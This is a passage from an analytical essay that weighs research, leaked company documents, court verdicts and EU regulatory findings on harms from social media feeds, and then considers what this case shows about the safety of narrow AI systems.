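The American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, the DSM-5, includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. *Digital addiction*, a Brookings Institution brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), acknowledges that researchers still dispute the definition. The dispute became practical in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms.

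Questionnaires about addiction can find symptoms in nearly everybody. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as moderate addiction, such as checking their phones as soon as they woke, which over 70% did. Such a common symptom does little to identify who needs help. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19% thought that their phones made their lives worse.

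The economists' definition is stricter, but it also covers a lot of ordinary behavior. In the same survey, people reported trouble controlling how much they exercised, saved and ate. Someone who joins a gym because she knows she won't run by herself has a self-control problem in this sense, but it isn't like an addiction to nicotine. Habit formation isn't bad in itself either, since people can also form a habit of following a good science channel.

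*The Production and Consumption of Social Media* (2021) offers a rival explanation for why people keep using something that makes them less happy. It argues that people read others' posts partly in exchange for attention to their own. Scrolling may be dull or unpleasant, but the likes and replies they get make it worthwhile. This fits the finding that people felt better without Facebook and yet had chosen to use it. It doesn't explain so well why they would give up money for a tool that locks them out, since people don't usually try to stop themselves from doing something they find worthwhile.

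The harm also has to be weighed against the apps' benefits. Allcott and his co-authors estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give their American users between $50 billion and over $300 billion in value. On those figures, social media is more like a good product that people overuse than like heroin.

People who object to the word "addiction" can still accept the evidence that many users want to cut down their use and have trouble doing so.

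### The collective trap

People may also stay on a platform because everyone else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each student three things, with real money at stake:

1. How much would we have to pay you to deactivate your account for four weeks while everybody else keeps theirs?
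2. How much would we have to pay you if the other participating students at your university were deactivating too?
3. Would you pay, or want to be paid, for all the participating students, including you, to deactivate?

| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment required if fellow students quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
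| Share who would be better off without the platform | 60% | 46% |

If a student's well-being on a campus without TikTok is set at $0, a TikTok user's answer to the third question puts her well-being at −$24 when she and the other students all use it. Her answer to the first question means that she would be $55 worse off if she alone quit, which puts her at −$79. She is therefore better off using TikTok than being the only one without it, but would be better off still if it did not exist. Students who didn't use the platforms gave answers of a similar size. In an earlier version of the results, summarized in the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, these non-users would have paid $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram.

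When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. The team also ran the experiment with map apps, where being left out hardly matters, and users wanted those apps to keep existing. So the students weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology companies.

The students knew the mass deactivation might never happen. The researchers promised to carry it out only if they could recruit two thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely wanted even more to be rid of the platform, which suggests that doubt about the deactivation did not produce the result. But the main figures exclude students who failed attention checks or regretted their choices, and college students are probably more exposed to social pressure than most people.

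The trap is a society-wide harm that experiments on individuals miss. Participants in the deactivation studies left while their friends stayed, so being left out reduced any relief they felt. Removing the platform for everyone might improve their well-being by more than 0.06 SD.

However, it is a poor example of harm by a recommender. Students wanted $39 to give up TikTok even if their fellow students had left, which would have left them largely with a feed of videos by strangers. Unless that figure reflects habit, they liked what the recommender gave them. They disliked the pressure created by other people's use, which a popular platform with a chronological feed could also create.

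Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies profit from making life worse for non-users. The companies' live tests could favor features that do this, even if nobody intended it.

### When Facebook came to college

A roll-out brings a platform to people who have never had it, often to a whole community at once, whereas deactivation takes it away from people who are used to it. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. Any nationwide trend affects both groups, so it drops out of the comparison.

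Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived on their campus, and more students said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The evidence suggests that this happened because students compared themselves unfavorably with other students. Since nearly everyone on a campus got access at the same time, the estimate includes effects that spread from one student to another, which the deactivation studies leave out.

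The harm in the college study can't be blamed on a recommender because, as Allcott and colleagues note, Facebook had no news feed at the time. Students looked up each other's profiles, and no algorithm chose which posts to show them. One of the best studies of harm to whole communities therefore concerns a platform without the kind of optimizer that Russell described. A ranked feed could make such comparisons worse by picking out the most enviable photos, or better by showing more strangers and fewer classmates, but we can't tell which from the college study.

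Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, used the spread of fast mobile internet in the same way, with surveys from 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Where 3G coverage expanded, people's approval of their government fell, and in Europe populist parties gained votes. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and fell more where it censored the traditional press.

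These are effects on whole societies, but they are effects of mobile internet, of which social media is only one part and its ranking a smaller one. Whether they are harms is also debatable. The study found that the internet helped people learn about real corruption, and someone who trusts a corrupt government less as a result is better informed.

### Polarization by age and country

In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) combined nine measures of polarization and found that it had grown more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although the older group was much less likely to be online. We would expect the reverse if social media were the main cause of polarization, because polarization would then have grown fastest among the people who used social media most.

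The same three economists compared twelve wealthy countries over four decades in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*. Affective polarization, or hostility toward political opponents, rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries, and fell in six. Facebook and YouTube spread through all twelve, so their arrival can't be enough by itself to increase this hostility.

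Neither comparison rules out an indirect effect through journalists and politicians, which could reach even retired people who never go online. Or social media might make things worse only in countries with certain conditions, such as two hostile parties and partisan cable news. But both explanations need their own evidence, and accepting either one means accepting that the simple version of the claim is wrong.

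### Adolescents

The most heated dispute is about teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused a large part of the rise in adolescent depression, anxiety and self-harm that began in the early 2010s. He points out that the rise came soon after teenagers got smartphones, that it was steeper among girls, who use social media more, and that it happened in several countries at about the same time. He also argues that studies of individuals understate the benefit of everybody leaving, because a girl who gives up Instagram by herself may become lonelier while her friends are still on it. The students in the trap experiment described much the same situation.

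By contrast, *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. That is a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose use is one SD above average would have well-being about 0.06 SD below average. Haidt and his colleagues reply that this analysis combines social media with television and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain 2 to 4% of the variation.

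Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature*, objected that even a correlation of that size doesn't show causation, because teenagers who are already depressed may turn to social media more. She wrote that she and hundreds of other researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt describes and found a mix of small effects, no effects and conflicting results.

Experiments should settle the direction of cause, but few involve children. Ferguson (2024), in *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health*, averaged 27 experiments and found an effect of about 0.09 SD, which was not statistically significant. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch objected that the average mixed experiments lasting a day with others lasting weeks. People who quit social media for only a day may feel just the withdrawal.

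The Instagram experiment is probably the most informative for this debate, since it was large, lasted for weeks and found its biggest effect in women aged 18 to 24. That effect, 0.111 SD, falls between the two sides' correlations. For men and women of that age together, the effect was about 17% as large as the decline in young Americans' emotional state between 2008 and 2022. Allcott and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because one person quitting for five weeks is very different from everyone joining over fifteen years. The effect on 13-year-olds may also differ from the effect on 18-year-olds.

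The two sides disagree more about how to interpret the numbers than about the numbers themselves. An effect of 0.1 SD is small for one girl, but it would matter a great deal if it applied to all girls and collective effects added to it. Odgers and Orben correctly note that nobody has demonstrated such collective effects, though Haidt is right that most of the existing studies could not have detected them.

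Governments have begun to restrict access for whole groups, which could help. At least 37 American states have laws or policies restricting phones in schools, according to the 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues, which cites several recent studies in which such restrictions improved students' well-being, their grades or both. Australia went further in 2024 with a law that bars children under 16 from the major platforms. Because the law applies to a whole age group, it comes closer than any deactivation study to everybody leaving. Allcott and colleagues consider it unclear whether no use at all is better for children than unregulated use, since many children get entertainment and friendship from the platforms. Enforcement is also a problem, both for the children and for anyone evaluating the law, because children who evade the ban will make its effects look smaller.

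### What would isolate the recommender's share

School phone bans and the Australian law remove the platform along with its ranking. New York's SAFE for Kids Act is a more useful test of ranking because it prohibits platforms from giving users under 18 an algorithmic feed without a parent's consent but lets them keep their accounts. If New York teenagers' sleep and mood improved relative to those of teenagers in similar states, the algorithmic feed would be a much more likely cause than social media in general. The comparison would still be imperfect, because parents can consent and the law may change other things too.

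A randomized version would have three groups: one with the usual feed, one with a chronological feed and one without the platform. If quitting improved emotional state by 0.06 SD and switching to the chronological feed improved it by 0.02 SD, ranking would account for about a third of the platform's effect on individuals. Judging by the precision of the Facebook deactivation study, reliably detecting a 0.02 SD effect would require roughly 100,000 participants, which only a platform could recruit.

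Addiction may be easier to study. Allcott and his co-authors distinguish features that are merely engaging from features that people would turn off if they could decide in advance. Researchers could have one group of users choose a ranked or a chronological feed on Sunday and keep it all week, and let another group make the same choice but switch at any time. If many people chose the chronological feed on Sunday, but those free to switch went back to the ranked one by Tuesday, the ranking itself would be causing use that they had decided against. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* gives some reason to expect this. It reports that most people who want to use Facebook less have specific aims, such as scrolling through the newsfeed less while still posting in a university group.

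## Company documents, court verdicts and case reports

Platforms can run experiments on millions of users, enough to detect effects that outside researchers would miss, but they seldom publish the results. Outsiders learn the results mainly when an employee leaks documents or a court orders a company to hand them over. These documents can also show what managers knew and why they chose one design over another. Reports on individual deaths and massacres cover harms too rare or extreme for a survey of volunteers to pick up.

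People arguing a case choose which evidence of this kind the public sees. Leakers copy the documents that seem alarming, and plaintiffs' lawyers quote the passages that help their clients. The companies may have many unremarkable or reassuring studies that remain unreleased. Case reports also start from a harm and look back for its cause, so they have no comparison group of similar people who used a different feed.

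### TikTok's control group

*Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that, in a private experiment, TikTok switched off a safeguard designed to break up long runs of harmful videos for 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, to compare them with everyone else. In a confidential document from 2023, now under a court seal, the company said it had to balance safety against "the ability to measure impact on DAU", meaning daily active users.

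Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, was one of the 15 million. He was randomly assigned to the group in January 2022 and died by suicide within a month. According to a letter from Senator Blackburn's office, TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks, about 540 a day, and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles.

The document is good evidence of how a company's outer loop works, because TikTok wanted to know how a safety feature would affect its activity figures. TikTok gave the safeguard to 90% of users and kept only a small group for validation. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* makes the plausible guess from this that TikTok already expected the safeguard to work.

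We can't tell from the death alone how much the safeguard would have helped. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if TikTok's users resembled the country as a whole, a group of 15 million would have roughly 175 suicides a month whatever feed they saw. We would need to know whether deaths, or less extreme signs of distress, were more common in the 10% than in the 90%. Users were assigned to the groups at random, so TikTok could have answered this better than any outside researcher. No such comparison seems to have become public.

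### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook's switch to the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric in January 2018 is the best-documented decision about a feed. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked the internal documents about it in 2021. Facebook said publicly that it wanted people to interact more with friends and family, but internally it was also worried about falling engagement. KVIA reports that by November 2019 a company researcher had concluded that the new metric quickly helped engagement.

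Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric was a typical weighted sum. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported on the documents, gave the weights as 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people interacting were. Before that adjustment, ten substantial comments from strangers arguing about a post could count for as much as 300 likes.

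Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that from 2017 Facebook gave reactions such as "love", "sad" and "angry" five times the weight of a like. One employee warned that this could put more controversial content than agreeable content in people's feeds, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The company's data scientists later confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxicity, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*.

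The Cato Institute objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love did far more to promote posts. This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook singled out anger for a reward, but the ratio doesn't measure what a publisher gained from making people angry. If an article would get 100 likes, and a harsher version would get 60 likes and 40 angry reactions, the harsher version would raise the score from 100 to 260 under the 2017 weights. Forty loves would have raised it just as much, so the formula rewarded strong feelings in general, and publishers had to find out which ones they could provoke most easily.

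Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that its new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal posts had trouble getting noticed. Political parties in Europe, India and Taiwan told Facebook's researchers that the change had "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%.

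These complaints matter because they describe a society-wide effect that experiments on individual users can't detect. They are only testimony, though, and a party that has chosen to attack its opponents may find it convenient to blame Facebook. Nieman Lab reported outside data from about fourteen months after the change, when divisive topics such as abortion and guns were doing well and angry reactions dominated many pages. It added that such content might have risen regardless of the algorithm. Facebook changed the ranking for everyone, which left no unaffected publishers for comparison.

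Facebook defended the change by pointing out that partisan divisions are much older than its algorithm, as Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge that the ranking made those divisions worse. The company later reduced the weight of the angry reaction in steps, reaching zero in 2020.

### Recommendations and extremist groups

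Arguments about radicalization often cite another leaked figure. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Facebook researcher had written in a 2016 internal presentation that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of these joins came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". The presentation covered large political groups in Germany, over a third of which contained extremist content. It is unclear whether the 64% covers Germany alone, and there is no good reason to apply it to Facebook today.

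The figure also needs a baseline, as does the figure for AfD content on TikTok. If recommendations also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, Facebook wasn't favoring extremists, although it was still helping them recruit. "Due to" presumably means people joined after seeing a recommendation, and some of them would have found the group anyway.

Still, the number is more worrying than most of what the YouTube audits found, because a single recommendation can have a lasting effect. Somebody who joins a group keeps getting its posts, much as people who followed conservative activists on X kept seeing the activists' posts after leaving the algorithmic feed. A Facebook spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had learned a lot since 2016 and was no longer the same. In 2021 Facebook said it would stop recommending political groups.

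### Myanmar

One of the most serious accusations against a recommender system concerns violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading for years on Facebook, which was most people's main use of the internet in Myanmar.

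The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. The mission did not find that ranking had caused the violence, but it called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to real-world harm. It also regretted that Facebook couldn't provide figures on hate speech in the country.

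Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that Facebook's algorithms had proactively amplified content inciting violence against the Rohingya, and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses and owed the victims compensation. Part of its evidence was an internal analysis of a video by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk. Over 70% of the views came from people to whom Facebook had suggested the video after they played a different one. This is evidence of amplification, because those viewers hadn't searched for the video. But the video was circulating after Facebook banned Wirathu in 2018, so it is only indirect evidence about the violence in 2017. The internal statements Amnesty cited about Facebook's effects around the world are also only indirect evidence about Myanmar in 2017. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) ranking change can't be to blame, because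 it came five months after the campaign against the Rohingya began.

At least two other causes would have operated even with a chronological feed. Military personnel secretly ran pages that appeared to be about entertainment or celebrities and used them to spread propaganda. When Facebook removed a network of accounts and pages linked to the military in August 2018, almost 12 million people were following it, and followers get a page's posts however the feed is ranked. Facebook also had too few moderators. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could read Burmese.

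Neither investigation estimated how much of people's exposure to hateful posts was due to ranking, let alone how much of the violence. Facebook could have estimated the effect on exposure from its own records by comparing the reach of these posts with their likely reach in a chronological feed. Myanmar is strong evidence that a platform can contribute to an atrocity when its owner neglects it, but much weaker evidence about how much the optimizer contributed.

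### Killings without a ranked feed

In 2017 and 2018, mobs in India killed more than twenty people after false rumors about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, had no ranked feed. It showed messages in the order they arrived, and people decided what to forward.

In a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, a former Google employee and prominent critic of the platforms, Rob Wiblin pointed out that WhatsApp had bad outcomes without advertisements or a recommender. He asked whether this suggested that these features weren't the problem. Harris replied that WhatsApp was indeed terrible and was causing mass lynchings. Rohin Shah, who had earlier questioned the evidence in Vendrov and Nixon's essay, complained that this counted against Harris's argument, though Harris spoke as if it were support.

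Shah is right that the killings show rumors can turn deadly without a recommender, but a recommender might still increase the number of deaths. WhatsApp in India is also a poor control for Facebook in Myanmar, because WhatsApp messages are private and come from people the reader knows, and because the Indian government wasn't running a campaign against kidnappers. In July 2018 WhatsApp limited forwarding in India to five chats at a time. If that slowed the rumors, the ease of forwarding, a design choice that involves no optimizer, deserves some of the blame people usually give to algorithms.

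Shah also suggested that social media seems to have made everyone worse partly because people now see bad behavior selected from hundreds of millions of others, instead of thousands, and their intuitions haven't adjusted. He called this anecdote and armchair speculation, but it also applies to case reports, because a platform with billions of users will have some connection to almost any kind of tragedy.

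### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first social media addiction lawsuit to reach trial, out of thousands filed. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley in court, said that social media platforms had hooked her as a child and caused anxiety, body dysmorphia (an obsessive worry about one's appearance) and suicidal thoughts. Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that the jury found the companies negligent in designing their platforms. It also found that the companies knew the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused Kaley substantial harm. The jury held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages.

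Kaley's lawyers attacked the design of the apps because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Instagram's "beauty" filters came up at the trial because Meta had allowed them although employees and 18 experts raised concerns. The next plaintiffs in line blamed autoplay and infinite scroll, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). None of these features is a recommender, although autoplay and infinite scroll deliver whatever the recommender has picked. Legal Reader's *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether Trial* reports that the plaintiffs also sued Snap, which stressed that Snapchat "opens to a camera, not a feed".

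In a California civil case, a plaintiff must persuade the jury that her claim is more likely true than not. The defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it need not be the only or main cause. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Meta argued that Kaley's problems came from a difficult childhood. The jury could have believed that her childhood caused much of the harm and still have found against Meta. YouTube argued that her account showed only brief daily use, and her lawyer replied that she had often watched without logging in.

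In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Judges who rule on such requests mainly consider whether the evidence could support the jury's decision, so the refusal isn't an independent assessment of the science. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

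Even if the jury was right about Kaley, its verdict doesn't measure harm to a population. If one platform seriously harmed one teenager in ten and another harmed one in ten thousand, each would still have many victims with cases as strong as hers among its tens of millions of users, and a trial of any one case would look much the same. The jury also had no reason to consider the teenagers who benefited.

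Some criticism of the verdict concerns the word "addiction". In court, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that use could be "problematic" but not "clinically addictive". He has an obvious interest in that answer, but Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, holds a similar view about most users. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), which also opposes the verdicts on legal grounds, quotes her as saying that the word may fit a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not the vast majority. She notes that much of the research relies on self-reports, and that many heavy users show no clinical impairment unless they had an earlier problem. She also thinks keeping the word for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms responsible.

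Her position is consistent with the verdict, because Kaley may be one of the severe cases. It is also consistent with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments, because an average can be small even if one or two percent of teenagers are severely harmed. That would be enough teenagers for many thousands of legitimate lawsuits.

### Settlements and later cases

Kaley's case was the only one in the Los Angeles series to reach a verdict by early November 2026. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports settlements in the next cases. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with one plaintiff, who then withdrew the remaining claims against Meta. All four companies settled with two other plaintiffs, known as S.J. and K.D.B., whose cases the court had combined. The first school district due for trial also settled.

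| Proceeding in 2026 | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March | $6 million, under appeal | Design of Meta's platforms and YouTube |
| New Mexico jury, March | $375 million penalty, later part of a combined $942 million | Consumer protection and the safety of children |
| US states against Meta, federal court, August | Settlement of $17 to $18 billion | Harm to teenagers |
| New Mexico judge, October | $25 billion, Meta says it will appeal | Misleading users about privacy and the handling of hate speech |

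The largest penalty has little to do with ranking, since it came from the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Meta settled with the states several days into a trial, the day after Mosseri testified and before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that Meta will pay the settlement over ten years and can withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube make similar agreements. Florida rejected the deal as too small. Meta says it agreed to strict time limits for teenagers, no access at night and no notifications during school hours. Those changes should reduce use, but they don't restrict what the feed maximizes.

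Such large payments don't necessarily amount to a confession, because a company facing about 9,800 injury cases can save legal fees and avoid unpredictable juries by settling even weak ones. Shah had already made a similar point against Harris, who treated changes at technology companies as proof that their critics were right. Shah replied that companies also change when enough people shout at them, whether or not the problem is serious. Settling also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of the news, so the public loses records that could show whether the claims were justified.

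### The European Commission's findings

European regulators have examined recommender systems more directly. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can therefore find a breach without proving that a platform harmed a given number of people, and it can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It issued several findings in 2026, all preliminary.

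In February the European Commission found fault with TikTok's infinite scroll and other features, which it said could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). In July the Commission reached similar conclusions about Instagram and Facebook. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) states that Meta disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, and that teenagers can easily dismiss its time-management tools. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender less focused on engagement. Meta disagreed and said the Commission had ignored steps such as its Teen Accounts, which let parents block access at night, according to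 Engadget's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding contestable.

The finding of November 6 is the most relevant to Russell's argument because it concerns TikTok's ranking itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analyzed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because they theorized that such videos do harm through repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while.

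If that is right, it is strong evidence for the third premise, that the objective departs from what people want, because users said what they didn't want and the system went back to showing it to them. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission found that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of such requests, and suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", and the company can still challenge them. Like those of any audit, the findings also describe only what users were shown, so the size of the effect on mental health remains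 an open question.

### Knowledge and incentives

These records are most useful for showing what people inside the companies knew. TikTok staff wrote that compulsive use interferes with sleep, schoolwork and relationships, according to documents that Michigan Public (2024) reported on. One executive said that the algorithm's power kept children from "sleep, and eating, and moving around the room". TikTok replied that the reporting relied on misleading quotes and outdated documents. TikTok has a point, because employees of a big company write down all sorts of worries, and these are not measurements of harm. Facebook's staff, however, measured which posts drew angry reactions and recorded what political parties told them about the 2018 change.

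The incentives are fairly clear too. Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes to the MSI ranking because he feared that people would engage less, according to Newser's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. TikTok accepted a risk to 15 million people so that it could measure daily use. As far as these documents show, neither company set out to make anyone angry or depressed. The documents also don't describe a recommender that had learned to change people so that they would engage more later, which the strong version of Russell's argument requires. In both cases, staff could see what the ranking was promoting, and managers weighed that against engagement.

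Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were just as active as before, so the company may have overestimated how much activity it would lose.

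## What the case shows about the safety of narrow AI

Even if the evidence had proved beyond dispute that recommenders harmed whole societies, the argument that narrow AI isn't safe would still rest on one type of software. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "isn't safe" means, and people who use the example often don't specify.

### What one case can prove

People who say that narrow AI isn't safe may mean any of these:

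- Some narrow systems can do large-scale harm.
- Narrow systems do large-scale harm often enough that we should expect it from a new one.
- Narrow systems are about as dangerous as general ones.

One sound case is enough to show that narrow systems can cause society-wide harm, but it is almost no evidence of how often they do. Writers on AI chose recommenders because they seemed to be doing damage, rather than picking a narrow system at random. If 200 kinds of narrow system were in wide use and only recommenders were harmful, the rate would be 0.5%. If another 19 were harmful and nobody had looked, the rate would be 10%, and the argument from recommenders would be the same.

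The weakest part of the case is its fifth premise, that the harm reaches society as a whole. Even without that premise, the case refutes a common argument for the safety of narrow systems, that software can't affect what people think if it only picks items from a list. In the experiment on X, switching on a ranking algorithm changed some people's political attitudes within seven weeks.

### What defenders of narrow AI claim

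The best-known defenders of limited AI systems don't claim that such systems are harmless. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which AI could become extremely capable as a large collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, with no single agent pursuing goals of its own. He argued that a service will tend to stick to its task, because doing anything else makes it less efficient and developers will select against that.

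Feeds expose a limit of that argument. If a series of posts changes a user so that she clicks more, showing her the series is a good way to get clicks, not a distraction from that task. Drexler knew that services could do harm while doing their jobs. He noted that companies already used AI to make games more addictive and to build "comfortable filter bubbles", and he expected "enormous scope for high-level AI systems to please the people they harm".

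His analysis of advice explains the problem more precisely. Suppose an AI system recommends a plan that is worth 10 points to a client who follows it. If the system describes the plan honestly, the client follows it with probability 0.5. If it exaggerates, the probability rises to 0.8. Developers could score the advice in two ways:

| Objective | Honest | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of following × value if followed | 5 | 8 |
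| Value if followed | 10 | 10 |

The system gains by manipulating the client under the first objective but not under the second, because under the second the value of following the plan doesn't depend on how likely the client is to follow it. An engagement-ranked feed is worse than either in this respect, because its score is mostly the probability that the user will respond and has no term for how good the response is for her. Drexler thought competition might push developers this way even when they knew better, because demand rewards appealing advice over helpful advice.

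Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, defends what he calls "tool AI". Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that he told a conference in Lisbon that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", and that tool AI could deliver an inspiring future without it. In *The Hopium Wars*, he defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals", and says that tool AI needs binding safety standards, as drugs and aircraft do. His definition doesn't mention narrowness or specify who "we" are. Meta controls its feed and uses it to accomplish specific goals, so the feed is a tool for the company. It probably isn't one for a teenager who presses "not interested" and keeps getting the same videos.

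Anthony Aguirre makes a similar case in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He locates the main danger in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. The Go-playing system AlphaGo is capable but narrow and easy to control. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is neither inherently safe nor inherently unsafe, and AGI to a pet tiger. He also lists addictive feeds among the significant threats from the kinds of AI he would permit, and writes that "our society's failure to control these dynamics so far does not bode well".

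In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without acting to change it. They divide agency into goals, intelligence and "affordances", the range of actions open to a system. They claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one would prevent most ways of losing control. They suggest several restrictions on agents, such as giving a system narrow knowledge, few possible actions and a short planning horizon. A typical feed ranker already has these restrictions, and they haven't prevented whatever harm feeds do. It is trained on data about users and posts, can only put posts in order, and predicts the next reaction.

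Bengio and colleagues offer the restrictions as protection against loss of control, so this isn't an objection to their proposal. People lose control of a system if they try to stop or change it and can't, because the system works against them. Feeds, if they do any harm, do a different kind, which a system can do even when there is no risk of losing control of it. People could change feeds but don't, because they haven't noticed the harm, disagree about it or profit from it.

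The difference matters for one proposed remedy, which is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. This makes sense for an agent about to delete a hospital's records. But suppose that showing one gloomy video has a one in ten million chance of tipping the viewer into a crisis. No sensible threshold would block it, yet ten billion showings would cause about a thousand crises. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to judge the ranking rule as a whole instead of each video.

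The recommender case refutes the view that an AI system needs no further safeguards once its developers have confined it to one job. It doesn't refute the more careful views of Drexler, Tegmark, Aguirre and Bengio, who all allow for harm from limited systems.

### Superhuman at what?

Writers on alignment often call recommenders superhuman in some respects, which makes them sound like an early version of the systems people fear. The description is fair if it refers to speed, data and scale. X's software evaluates about 1,700 posts for a user's feed, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost five hours to review the posts for a single feed.

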